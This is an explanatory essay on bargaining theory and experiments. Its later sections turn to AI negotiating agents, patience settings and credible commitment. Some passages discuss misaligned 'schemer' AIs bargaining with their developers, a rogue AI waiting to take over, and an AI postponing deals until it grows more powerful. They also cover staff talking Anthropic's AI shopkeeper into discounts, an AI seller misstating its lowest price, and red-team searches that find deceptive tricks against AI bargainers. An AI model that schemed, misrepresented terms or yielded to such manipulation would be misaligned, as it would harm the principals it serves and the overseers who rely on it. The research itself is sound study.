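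Ochs and Roth concluded that the money these bargainers received did not measure what they wanted, and found similar behaviour when they reanalysed earlier experiments. The client might have refused because he thought 30 was unfair. But someone who had decided never to take less than 40 would have done the same, so the counter-offers alone do not show why he refused.

### Making one side more patient

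Ochs and Roth reduced the money after each refusal instead of making participants wait. A participant with a discount factor of 0.4 therefore had to calculate how much a refusal would reduce the money, but did not need to be impatient.

Other experiments followed Rubinstein's model, using shrinking sums and no fixed last round. Fu and colleagues report that in a 1990 study by Weg, Rapoport and Felsenthal, most pairs agreed immediately, as the theory predicts, but rules of thumb based on equality explained the division better than the equilibrium did.

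Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson (2007), in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, gave the two sides unequal discount factors and looked at how opening proposals changed from one game to the next. They compared these proposals with the predictions of a model of short-sighted players, who choose what is best for the moment without thinking through the whole game. For example, if the last deal was an even split of 100 and the client has a discount factor of 0.8, a short-sighted freelancer may reason that the client would take 40 now instead of waiting for 50, and so ask for 60. The model was good at predicting whether an opening proposal would be above or below the previous agreement, but the researchers had to add a tendency to refuse unequal offers to explain the size of the difference.

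In some experiments, participants actually had to wait for their money. *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) describes an early one, published by Paola Manzini in 2001. She measured how much her participants discounted delayed payments, then told each proposer the opponent's discount factor. Opening offers had almost no relation to that factor, and she concluded that bargaining distracts people from thinking about time.

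Kim and colleagues randomly assigned payment delays rather than looking for patient people, so the two groups differed only in how long a refusal would make them wait. The 348 students bargained in pairs over $50, and each played ten games. All the bargaining took place in a single session, but each refusal delayed one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month, and both players knew this. After any refusal, there was also a 25% chance that the game would end and both players would get nothing.

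Players with the weekly delay asked for an average of 54.1% of the surplus when they made the first proposal, and players with the monthly delay asked for 52.1%, a small but statistically clear difference. About half of all first proposals were exactly even splits, and responders accepted about three quarters of first proposals.

It is harder to say how far this falls short of the theory. Kim and colleagues make no exact prediction because they don't know the students' discount rates. But we can calculate what Rubinstein's model would predict at a given rate, assuming that both players are indifferent to risk:

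| | Weekly player's opening demand | Monthly player's opening demand |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, all ten games | 54.1 | 52.1 |
| Observed, last five games | 54.7 | 51.5 |
| Model, discount rate of 20% a year | 58.5 | 56.3 |
| Model, discount rate of 100% a year | 63.0 | 53.7 |

At a discount rate of 20% a year, the predicted difference is 2.2 points, almost exactly what the students showed. The difference is small because each refusal carries a one-in-four chance of losing everything. For a player who expects $25, that chance costs $6.25 per refusal, while an extra month's wait costs about 41 cents. Without the risk of termination, the model predicts that the weekly player would get about 81% of the money. At a discount rate of 100% a year, it predicts a difference of about 9 points, much larger than the students showed. The experiment therefore shows that patience helps a bargainer, but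 not that it helps as much as Rubinstein's formula predicts.

Heggedal and McKay (2024) ran a harder test in a follow-up. They kept the weekly and monthly delays, removed the risk of termination, and ended the talks after two or three rounds. At a discount rate of 20% a year, the first proposer should get less than 2% of the money with two rounds and more than 98% with three, because the side that makes the last offer can take nearly everything. According to Fu and colleagues, the number of rounds made no difference, and changes in the discount factors had only small and mixed effects. Kim and colleagues say that the follow-up replicated their own findings about time preferences.

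### When the money would have come late anyway

The advantage of patience also depended on whether players could be paid immediately. In a second version of Kim and colleagues' experiment, both players had to wait an extra week to be paid, even if they agreed in the first round. Under this delay, the weekly players had no clear advantage over the monthly ones. They still demanded more only among proposers who asked for more than half.

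In a third version, both players lost a week with each refusal, but only one of them had the extra week's wait. That player asked for more, 53.3% against 51.9%, although the extra wait would make no difference if people discounted at a constant rate.

The usual explanation is *present bias*, a preference for getting money now over getting it at any later date. Suppose a person values any later payment at 10% less than an immediate one, in addition to ordinary discounting. If he can be paid today, he loses that 10% by refusing. If the money cannot arrive before next week, the 10% reduction applies whether he accepts or refuses, so he can refuse more easily. By the same reasoning, a freelancer whose clients always pay thirty days late would be a slightly tougher negotiator.

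Kim and colleagues also measured some participants' time preferences directly. More patient people tended to ask for more, but almost none of these relationships were statistically significant. Since the assigned delays did affect the bargaining, how patient the other side thinks someone is may matter more than how patient they actually are.

### Haggling on eBay

People who trade on eBay choose what to bargain over and pay with their own money. Sellers can invite offers on an item with a fixed price, and each side can then make up to three offers, with 48 hours to answer each one. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) analysed bargaining on more than 25 million listings. A third of the talks ended in immediate agreement, and the rest ended in a later agreement or none.

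Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018) give more detail in a working paper of the same title. The average first offer was 61% of the listed price. Sellers accepted 33% of first offers, countered 27% and declined 40%, and 45% of all talks ended in a sale. Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, put the rate of immediate agreement at about 17% and do not explain why it differs from the earlier figure. With either figure, most talks do not end in the immediate agreement that Rubinstein's model predicts.

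Negotiations can fail because the item is worth more to the seller than to the buyer, but this does not explain every failure. Freyberger and Larsen (2021), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, estimate that for the median product, 43% of negotiations fail even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

Backus and colleagues measured patience by whether buyers later chose the slowest delivery. For used goods, buyers who did so paid less by about 7% of the item's usual price, or 6% after allowing for both sides' experience. For new goods, the difference was not significant. This fits the theory, but buyers who choose slow delivery to save a few dollars may instead care more about money and be more willing to walk away. Choice of delivery also explained less than 0.1% of the variation in prices of used goods.

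In these data, sellers who accepted the buyer's second offer had already come down by about $13. Those who declined it and ended the talks had come down by less than $6, although the buyer had raised his offer by more. They may have been trying to look stubborn, or the item may have been worth more to them. Listed prices were also much higher in the second group, so the comparison cannot show whether holding firm benefits sellers.

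If the freelancer asks for 290 and the client offers 230, a counter-offer of 260 *splits the difference*. About 7% of eBay offers did this almost exactly, and other things being equal, they were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to succeed. Surprisingly, they succeeded more often than offers that were slightly more generous to the other side.

The halfway price depends on the two sides' offers, so splitting the difference isn't the same as dividing the surplus evenly. If the freelancer had asked for 310 and the client had still offered 230, the halfway price would have been 270. Backus and Tadelis point out that if people split the difference, they should open with extreme offers to move the halfway point in their favour.

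People also split the difference outside eBay. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) documents the habit in seven settings, including used cars, injury claims, housing, rickshaw rides and international tariffs. The paper shows that splitting the difference can be an equilibrium when neither side knows what the deal is worth to the other, so people who do it need not be giving up money for the sake of fairness.

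### Fairness, inexperience and small stakes

One explanation for these results is that people care about fairness and will give up money to avoid an unfair deal. A simple version explains much of what Ochs and Roth found. Suppose everyone refuses any offer below 40 of the 100, and everyone knows this. In their games, a responder who refuses can get at most 60 in the next round, which is worth at most 36 to him now, since no discount factor was above 0.6. The first proposer therefore offers 40 and keeps 60 in all eight versions of the game. Her advantage does not depend on the discount factors, which matches the data. It also makes sense for such a responder to refuse 30 and then ask for 60.

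With such a rule, patience can still affect the split, but only within the range of 40 to 60. If the freelancer discounts at 5% a year and the client at 6%, she gets 54.5 in Rubinstein's model when offers are frequent, so the rule changes nothing. If the client discounts at 20%, she would get 80 in the model, but the rule limits her to 60.

Another explanation is that people start with the habits of everyday life and need time to learn how the game works. In Kim and colleagues' main version, the weekly players asked for only 0.8 points more than the monthly players in the first five games, but 3.2 points more in the last five. In the meta-analysis, inexperienced proposers offered more than experienced ones. In *Bargaining Outcomes as the Result of Coordinated Expectations*, the bargainers begin with different ideas of what the other side will accept and gradually settle on a shared convention.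 But they did not learn to play the equilibrium for people who care only about money, because the threat to refuse small offers kept the convention in place.

The amounts in most experiments are also small. Refusing an insulting offer of 20% costs a person $2 when the total is $10, but $2,000 when it is $10,000. In the meta-analysis, people refused less often when the sums were larger. The effort of haggling also matters. On eBay, buyers were more likely to pay the full price for items listed under $50, and sellers of cheap items were more likely to accept an offer than to counter it. Backus and Tadelis warn that results from laboratory games with small sums may therefore not apply to larger deals.

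These explanations are compatible. People can dislike unfair terms, accept them when refusing would cost a lot of money, and need a few games to learn what others will refuse. Together, the explanations suggest that patience should matter more in a wage dispute or a takeover than in a laboratory. But small stakes can't fully explain moderate offers, since Keniston and colleagues found that people also split the difference over houses and tariffs.

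### A readiness to refuse as a commitment

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that a dislike of unfair terms can make a person better off, even though acting on it costs money. Suppose the freelancer needs money quickly and discounts at 20% a week, while the client discounts at 5%. In Rubinstein's model, she gains about 20 from the deal. Now suppose any offer that gave her a gain of less than 40 would make her so angry that she would rather have no deal, and the client knows it. He can no longer get a price below 240 by delaying, so he offers 240. She gains about 20 more than before, without having to reject an offer.

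The freelancer's anger works like Schelling's commitments, but it has an advantage over most of them because the client can't pay anyone to remove it, the way a bettor can pay to cancel a bet. She also doesn't have to decide at the time whether refusing is worth the money. If she did, the client would expect her to take the 20.

Anyone can claim to be easily offended, but Frank argues that feelings are hard to fake because they show in people's faces, voices and past behavior. If he is right, the client can sometimes tell whether someone would really refuse or is bluffing.

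The students in these experiments usually bargain anonymously, so they can't judge each other's character, but proposers still offer about 40% because they know that many people would refuse less. A responder who would happily take 1 gets these offers too, because the proposer can't tell him from people who would refuse. He benefits from their willingness to refuse without ever giving up money himself.

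A sense of fairness protects a weak bargainer better than it helps a strong one. The client can accept a price of 240 and still gain 60, but if the freelancer would be offended by anything below 270, she may lose the job to someone less demanding. A sense of fairness can also prevent a deal when the two sides disagree about what is fair. If she thinks 260 is fair, he thinks 240 is, and both would rather walk away than accept a worse price, they will not reach a deal even though there is 100 to share.

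## Whether an AI would have more patience, better alternatives and less fear of risk

An AI system does not tire, take offence or have rent to pay, but this does not necessarily let it outwait any person, because a bargainer's strength in these models depends on what the bargainer stands to gain or lose. An AI that negotiates for a firm has nothing of its own at stake, so its advantages differ from those of an AI that pursues its own ends.

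### Patience on behalf of a principal

Suppose the client is now a firm that negotiates through an AI. If the job starts a month late, the firm loses a month's profit and the AI loses nothing, so the firm's discount rate is the one that matters. Say the firm discounts at 5% a year and the freelancer, who has to borrow to pay her rent, at 60%. In Rubinstein's model with frequent offers, the firm gets 92 of the 100. If the firm is short of cash instead and the rates are reversed, it gets 8, however good its AI is.

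Using an AI does let the firm choose the discount factor that its agent applies from one round to the next. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) distinguishes a principal's *economic patience*, its real cost of waiting, from *strategic patience*, the patience with which it tells its agent to bargain. Classical theory uses one discount factor for both, because a round of talks takes real time. Two AI agents can exchange offers in seconds, while the date of the contract depends on how fast people review and approve it, so the two kinds of patience can differ.

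In theory, a firm could gain a lot by choosing its AI's discount rate. Suppose the firm and the freelancer both really discount at 10% a year, which gives an even split, and the firm tells its AI to bargain as if its rate were 1%. If the freelancer believes that 1% is the firm's true rate, the firm gets 91% of the surplus. The instruction costs the firm nothing, since the two sides agree at once. If the freelancer gives her own AI the same instruction, the split is even again.

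Instructing an AI to bargain more patiently than the firm it represents costs the firm money if the other side does not give in. An AI told to use a discount rate of 1% a year would turn down 50 today for 50.05 in a month, although the month's delay costs the firm about 0.40. The freelancer also has little reason to believe an announced rate, because a firm in a hurry would announce the same one.

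### An experiment with announced patience

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. One agent played a supplier who makes a product for 30 a unit, and the other played a retailer who sells it for 60. Only the retailer knew whether demand would be around 80 units or around 40. The agents took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and both got nothing if they failed to agree within ten rounds. Each agent knew both sides' discount factors, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

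In the main experiment, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, 98.9% of talks ended in a deal. Ignoring delay, the agents realised 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and only 66% of the surplus was left after discounting at the announced factors. The loss from delay is partly artificial, since a firm does not lose a tenth of its gain in the few seconds a round takes. More seriously, one side accepted a deal that lost it money in 19.2% of cases with the weakest models, which never happened with the strongest.

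Patience changed the split between AI agents in the direction that theory predicts, but less than half as far. When the buyer had a discount factor of 0.4 and the seller 0.9, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with a predicted 13%. With the factors reversed, the buyer got 71%, compared with a predicted 91%. The difference between the two cases was therefore 31 points instead of 78. People in Ochs and Roth's experiment hardly responded to discount factors, so the AI agents may be closer to the theory, although the two games differ in many ways. Buyers gained little from going first. They got 54.1% when they made the first offer and 52.8% when they did not, while Rubinstein's model predicts a difference of about 8 points.

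In Liang and Xu's experiment, four factors together explained about 15% of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus: announced patience, the strength of the model, the buyer's demand and who went first. The 90% that Liang and Xu report for patience is its share of this explained variation, so patience accounts for about 14% of the total. The variation that the four factors don't explain includes chance and differences between the companies' models. When models bargained against themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When the strongest models of two companies met, swapping the buyer and seller moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Replacing a stronger model with a weaker one from the same company moved it by a similar amount, and changing the patience settings moved it by about 35 points.

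The researchers also tested whether a firm should tell its agent to be as patient as possible. They kept the opponent's discount factor at 0.9, set the agent's at 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9, and valued the results for a principal whose true factor was 0.9. For sellers, 0.9 was the best setting on average with all nine models. For buyers, it was best with four models, and a lower setting was better with the other five. The largest reported improvement was 278, about 18% of the average surplus in the game, with GPT-4o-mini at a setting of 0.7.

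This contradicts Rubinstein's model, in which more patience never hurts. Part of the reason may be that patient agents haggle for longer. When the seller's discount factor was 0.9, talks lasted 3.4 rounds with a buyer at 0.9 and 3.1 with a buyer at 0.7. But a principal would lose only about 3% of the gain to the extra delay, so the delay cannot explain most of the improvement.

Choosing the best setting for each model and situation would have earned buyers 75 more on average and sellers 18 more, or about 5% and 1% of the average surplus. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best settings after seeing the results, with only 15 talks per setting in each situation. The best choice also depended on the principal's real patience. With a true discount factor of 0.7, seven of the nine models did better as sellers when they bargained as though it were 0.9.

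These results come from talks in which both agents accepted the announced figures as true and neither had an outside option. Real opponents would have to guess how patient a firm is, which Liang and Xu did not test. They also note that commercial negotiating systems generally work from contract terms, permitted ranges and fallback rules, without a discount factor. When they removed discounting from the instructions, the talks lengthened from 3.4 rounds to 4.0, but the agents realised about as much of the surplus as before.

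### Replying in a minute

An AI can also answer faster than a person. In Rubinstein's model, a bargainer's discount rate affects the split only through its product with the time that bargainer takes to reply. The table shows the firm's share when the firm discounts at 5% a year and the freelancer at 60%.

| Firm replies in | Freelancer replies in | Firm's share of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A day | A day | 92.3 |
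| A minute | A day | 99.99 |
| A minute | An hour | 99.9 |
| A minute | A minute | 92.3 |
| A day | A minute | 0.8 |

In the second row, the freelancer gets less than one cent of a 100-dollar surplus, because the deal is delayed by a day when she refuses an offer but by only a minute when the firm does. A real firm is unlikely to do so well, if only because a day's delay costs the freelancer only 16 cents. The smallest unit of money matters here, as van Damme and colleagues found. If both sides expect her to get 6 dollars, she can credibly refuse 5.99, because waiting a day for 6 dollars costs her slightly less than a cent. By that reasoning, she could keep about 6 dollars of the 100. People who refuse unfair offers would get much more.

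The table also assumes that the firm can settle as fast as its AI can make offers. Liang and Xu point out that human review and approval set the pace of a deal. If a manager has to approve every new price and takes a day to do it, the firm's reply time is a day and its share falls back to 92.3. Often a refusal also doesn't delay the work. If the work cannot start before next month, the two sides can exchange offers for weeks without losing anything, and neither speed nor patience should matter until the start date gets close.

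If the freelancer also bargains through an AI, both sides can reply in a minute and the firm loses its speed advantage. In the last row of the table, her AI replies in a minute while the firm waits for its manager, and her share in the model is 99.2. That result is no more believable than the one in the second row. More likely, delegating just restores the terms she would have had at equal speed.

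Her AI may also help her hide how badly she needs the money. She can tell it to bargain as if her discount rate were 5% a year, and an AI does not sound anxious when it refuses an offer. If the firm believes the 5%, the split in Rubinstein's model is even. Liang and Xu's results suggest that two AI agents would divide the surplus more equally than the model predicts even if the firm knew her true rate. That would help her here, but it would hurt her in a negotiation where she was the more patient side.

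### How patient an AI would be for itself

An AI that wanted something for itself would have its own reasons to wait or to hurry. Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a highly advanced AI may be functionally immortal, so even decades of waiting could seem unimportant to it. He is writing about a hostile takeover, but the argument also applies to bargaining. In Rubinstein's model with frequent offers, an AI that did not discount the future would get the whole surplus when bargaining with any person who did.

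Fast thinking does not obviously weaken this argument. An AI that does a year's worth of human thinking in a day does not lose more from a day's delay, unless it has a better use for the day. A more serious objection is that an AI that could live indefinitely may not expect to.

*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that early "schemers", AI systems that hide aims in conflict with their developers' aims, would have a short horizon. According to the paper, they will probably have little chance of gaining power and should expect more capable successors to make them obsolete. A successor might share the earlier AI's goals or reward it for its help, but the earlier AI cannot count on either.

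Suppose an AI does not discount future gains, but expects its developer to replace it in a year on average. If the people it bargains with can continue the same talks with its successor, only the AI loses the deal when it is replaced. It then bargains as if it discounted at 100% a year, and against people who discount at 5%, it gets less than 5% of the surplus. If it expected to last twenty years, the split would be even. If the people could not make the deal with a successor, both sides would want to settle before the replacement, and the AI would get about 51% even if it expected to last only a year.

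Much depends on what the AI wants. Redwood Research proposes paying an AI through a donation to a foundation that would serve its interests, with most of the money held back until people can check whether the AI kept its side of the deal. An AI with a high discount rate would not find this attractive. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* likewise predicts that short-term payments will appeal to AIs that care mainly about the near future, and long-term influence to more ambitious ones. An AI that cares about a cause that will outlast it has no reason to mind being shut down after the deal, but it still loses if its developer shuts it down before the deal.

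An AI might also wait because it expects a better position later. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that people cannot trust AI systems to keep to a bargain struck today, because the systems will probably become much more powerful and could then demand better terms. Suppose an AI could get 24 on its own now and 56 in two years. Even discounted at 20% a year, the 56 would be worth about 38 today, so the AI would have reason to put off a deal that only matched its current prospects. This reasoning fits a system that keeps improving, because if the developer replaces it with a different model, the successor gets the stronger position.

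### Thousands of talks at once

Software can also give a firm better alternatives by making each additional negotiation cheap. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart uses AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and such agents let firms bargain with suppliers they could not otherwise afford to negotiate with individually. How much this reduces the firm's loss from a failed deal depends on whether the suppliers could replace one another.

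Suppose the firm needs one job done and 20 freelancers could do it equally well, with lowest acceptable prices spread evenly between 200 and 300. On average, the cheapest would work for about 205 and the next cheapest for about 210. If they all bid down to their lowest prices, replacing the cheapest would cost the firm only about 5 more. The cheapest freelancer therefore cannot get more than about 210, even if the job is worth 300 to the firm and she is very patient. A manager who could talk to only one freelancer at a time might never have found the other 19.

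The result is different if the firm is negotiating 1,000 separate jobs, each of which only one freelancer can do. If it expects to gain 50 from each, losing one deal costs it just 0.1% of its total gain, but it still loses the full 50, because no other freelancer can do that job. It would rather pay 299 than go without. Having many talks gives it no outside option in any of them, so the split in Rubinstein's model does not change. A firm with many deals can bear to lose a few to build a reputation for toughness, but that is a separate advantage.

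Freelancers can use the same technology. If an AI contacts 20 clients for a freelancer who has time for only one job, the clients have to compete for her. When both sides search widely, the scarcer side has the advantage.

An AI that bargains for itself would probably have poor alternatives at first. Redwood Research calls a misaligned AI "early" if it has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. By the outside option principle, a poor alternative does not reduce the AI's share by itself. The alternatives of the people it bargains with are a bigger problem for it. According to Redwood Research, the most they would pay depends mainly on how much the AI can help them and whether they could deal with another AI instead. If another AI would do the same work for 10, the first cannot get more than 10.

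The developer may also be the only party the AI can deal with. The taxonomy points out that developers could train their AI systems to refuse deals with anyone else. By default, an AI also forgets a negotiation when it ends, while the people remember it. They could find out the least it would accept in one conversation and use that in the next. Redwood Research suggests that companies promise to compensate an AI for the risk of revealing such information.

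### Spreading the risk

The 1,000 separate jobs do help the firm in another way. Suppose it could get 51 instead of 50 from each freelancer by pushing harder, but each deal would then have a 2% chance of falling through. It would lose about 20 deals and gain about 49,980 in total, almost the same as the 50,000 it would get without pushing. Luck would usually change the 49,980 by only a few hundred. The firm can therefore treat each deal as if it were indifferent to risk, even if its owners would hate to gamble with the whole 50,000.

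A freelancer with one job offer cannot average out her luck in this way. If she pushes for 51 and the deal falls through, she gets nothing. With no savings and square-root utility, she would get only a third of the surplus under Nash's rule, as the cautious client did earlier.

Her savings make a big difference. If she values her total wealth by its square root, her share under Nash's rule is:

| Her savings | Her share of 100 | Firm's share |
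|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 41.8 | 58.2 |
| 100 | 47.7 | 52.3 |
| 1,000 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The firm's advantage matters for someone negotiating a year's salary, but hardly at all for someone selling a used bicycle.

The firm's calculation also assumes that its deals fail independently. If one AI model conducts all 1,000 talks with the same instructions, a single mistake can affect them all. If there is a 2% chance that the model has misjudged what freelancers in general will accept, and that mistake would make all the talks collapse, the firm faces a 2% risk of losing everything, just as the freelancer does. Liang and Xu similarly warn that automation multiplies systematic errors as well as gains.

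An AI agent may also be more or less cautious than the firm it works for. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that have to stop once their resources run out, and shows that this can make them choose differently from the people who employ them. Suppose a firm switches off any purchasing agent that closes fewer than eight of its ten deals. An agent that could still close all ten might haggle normally. But an agent that has closed seven and has one deal left to negotiate would do best to accept almost any price, even though the firm never asked it to bargain so cautiously.

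### Choosing how cautious an AI is

Developers can also train an AI to dislike risk. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of an agent that is cautious about its own resources, then trained four language models to behave as if they had such a description in their instructions. They aimed for an agent that would value a coin toss for $100 or nothing at about $38. The training made the models substantially more cautious, though it worked better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models. The Gemma models' caution extended only weakly to decisions about a user's money, so an AI trained this way may still take risks on its principal's behalf.

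In all four models, the training also increased the preference for smaller rewards now over larger ones later. Both changes would weaken the bargaining position of an AI that wanted something for itself.

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, want developers to make AIs risk-averse, because a risk-averse AI that turned out to have harmful aims would prefer a small, reliable payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion. They estimate that the payments could be as low as about 10 cents a day, although they give practical and moral reasons for paying more.

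Under Nash's rule, a cautious AI would be cheap to deal with. Suppose an AI has exactly the risk attitude that Dhoot and colleagues aimed for, and bargains with a side that is indifferent to risk. It gets about $44 of a $100 surplus, $218 of $1,000 and $457 of $10,000. It values each further dollar so much less than the last that it will not risk losing the deal for a larger share. An AI without this training might value every dollar equally, and would then ask for half of the $10,000.

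### What the person keeps

None of these advantages, not even an AI's unlimited patience, lets the other side push a person below the value of her outside option. Suppose the freelancer discounts at 60% a year and replies once a day to a firm whose AI replies in a minute. In Rubinstein's model, the firm gets almost all of the surplus of 100. But if she can leave to take the other client's offer of 230, the firm must at least match it, so she gains 30 and the firm 70. If the firm has found someone cheaper and won't match the offer, she takes the other job and still gains 30.

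An alternative can also reduce how much she loses by fearing risk. Suppose she has no savings, a square-root utility and an outside offer worth 30 to her if the talks collapse. Nash's rule then gives her 62, compared with 33.3 without the offer. She would get 65 if she were indifferent to risk, so her caution lowers her share by only 3.

How well her outside option protects her depends on what the other client would offer. If two firms each value her work at 300 and she has time for only one job, they will bid the price up towards 300, however patient their AI agents are. But if the other client has no competitors either and bargains through the same kind of AI, it may offer barely more than the 200 that covers her time and trouble, and she may end up with little more than that.

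## Whether an AI can commit itself more credibly than a person

If a firm's AI could bind itself to a price, the freelancer's patience and reply speed would no longer matter. A firm can easily meet one of the conditions that Schelling's house buyer faced, committing early, because it can fix a price before the first customer appears. It is harder for the firm to show customers that it cannot change the price.

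### Prices set by code

A firm can take the pricing decision away from anyone the other side might persuade. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that negotiates freight rates for a broker. Ordinary code calculates every offer and a language model only puts the numbers into sentences, so a carrier's charm or anger doesn't change the price. A human negotiator might give in because he is tired or embarrassed to keep repeating the same figure.

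Handing a decision to a program binds the person who hands it over. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this delegation as a behavioural commitment, since people cannot change course halfway through a game when the other side upsets them. In one experiment it cites, people behaved more fairly in bargaining games when they acted through a programmed agent, so they did not use the commitment just to demand more.

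However, the freight system is less committed than it looks. The carrier cannot talk the price up, but the broker can change its target price at any moment during the talks. The designers made the offers change with the target because the broker would otherwise overpay for some loads and lose others.

The minimum price in the code also matters. Suppose the freelancer's software accepts anything from 200 up, because 200 covers her time and trouble. A client who can read the code offers 200, and she gains nothing. If the software refuses anything under 260, he pays 260 and she gains 60. So she benefits from showing him a limit above her true lowest price, but she would be tempted to lower that limit if he refused.

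A firm whose AI deals with thousands of customers can also build a reputation without revealing its code, because shoppers already compare results. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *The price isn't right* reports that the fashion retailer Oh Polly lets customers haggle with a chatbot called Nibble. One shopper negotiated a dress down from its sale price of £88 to £76, and more than 41,000 people watched her video about it. That kind of publicity gives a shop a reputation for conceding to hagglers.

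### Programs that read each other

When both bargainers are programs, each can make its commitment depend on the other's. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting.

The two trading firms in the earlier example earn 40 each if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. If only one cooperates, it loses 20 and the other earns 60. When they play this game once, each firm earns 20 more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so neither cooperates and both earn nothing.

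Now suppose each firm has to submit a program, and both submit this rule:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, take advantage.*

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each firm earns 40. If one firm submits anything else, the other's program detects the difference and defects, leaving the first firm with at most 0. Neither firm can gain by changing only its own program. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*. It doesn't depend on future dealings, a reputation or a court.

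He also proved, more generally, that programs can sustain any outcome of the players' strategies that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others did their worst against it. For these firms, that includes very unequal outcomes. If the shared program makes the first firm always cooperate and the second cooperate only half the time, the first firm expects 10 and the second expects 50, but the first would get nothing if it switched to another program. Reading each other's code therefore makes agreements possible, but the two sides still have to bargain over which program to submit, and so over how to divide the gain.

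The rule of cooperating only with an identical program is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of the code ends the cooperation, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* studies programs that run the opposing program to see what it does, so that programs with the same behavior are treated as equivalent.

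A third approach is to write a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will. Andrew Critch and others showed that two such programs cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each has to prove something about a program that is itself looking for a proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe this result in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

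Language models can now write programs like these. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that read their opponents' code, and populations of them converged on approximate program equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that know only part of what their opponent will do. With no information, the programs play the ordinary game, where both firms take advantage. In their experiments, the programs sustained more cooperation when they could find out more about each other.

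A person has no source code to submit, so she can join such a game only by letting software act for her. Otherwise she can use contracts, in which each side's promise depends on the other's and a court enforces both. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats contracts and shops' promises to match a competitor's price as conditional commitments of the same kind.

### What a customer can check

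A customer who bargains with a firm's AI usually sees only its messages, so he has little reason to believe it when it writes that it cannot go below a certain price. In one trial in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a seller implied that $2.45 was about its lowest price when it could have accepted $2.08. In another, a seller run on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 volunteered its true lowest price of $1.20 midway through the talks and still sold for $1.55. A buyer who saw only the messages could not have told which seller to believe.

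Special hardware can provide some proof of which program produced an AI's reply. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a method in which the firm runs a publicly available program in an isolated part of a computer. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs a document containing that fingerprint and a code derived from the customer's message and the reply. The customer's software calculates a fingerprint from the public program and compares it with the signed one. If they match, the customer knows that this program produced the reply.

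This proof is rarely available for language models that firms rent through the cloud, according to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026). One substitute is to rerun the same model on the recorded messages and compare the results, but few shoppers could do this.

Even a perfect proof covers only the program that wrote the reply. The firm can run a different one tomorrow, and a customer who expects that can wait. Reading the code helps only if the code is simple. A customer who sees the freight system's formula can work out what it will offer, but if a language model makes the decision, he could read every instruction and still not know when it will concede. For most people, a published price that a court would enforce is better evidence than a fingerprint.

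### Talking a language model into a discount

In 2025, Anthropic had a version of Claude, its AI model, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Staff talked the AI shopkeeper into handing out many discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving away items, including a tungsten cube. After one employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when almost all the customers were staff, the shopkeeper announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

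In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company used newer models and gave the AI shopkeeper a manager, another AI built on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, and it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Human buyers who have sworn not to go above a price get around the promise in a similar way, by giving more on other terms.

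Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Requiring the shopkeeper to follow a procedure, such as checking costs before naming a price, worked better than adding the manager. Better instructions also reduced the unwise discounts. These changes helped the shop, but a customer who knew how often people rewrote the instructions would have had no reason to treat any version as final.

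Those were 2025 models, and newer ones may be harder to persuade. But an AI that holds firm against ordinary customers can still lose to an opponent that practises on it. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) built such an opponent in *Profit is the Red Team*. Their software wrote many versions of the opponent's instructions, played each repeatedly against the same AI bargainer, and kept the versions that earned the most. The two sides split 100 points, and each needed 30 to break even, so the surplus was 40.

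The search raised the opponent's average gain by between 19 and 45 points across six models. Against five of them, the opponent got more than the whole surplus, so those models accepted terms worse than no deal. Some of the opponent's methods were deceptive, so the figures do not measure what honest bargaining would achieve. When the researchers turned the lost games into written rules for the AI, most of the tricks stopped working. This is weaker evidence that the rules would stop tricks found by a new search.

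### Starting the conversation again

A customer can do by hand what that software did. If the AI keeps no record of him, he can close the conversation and start a new one.

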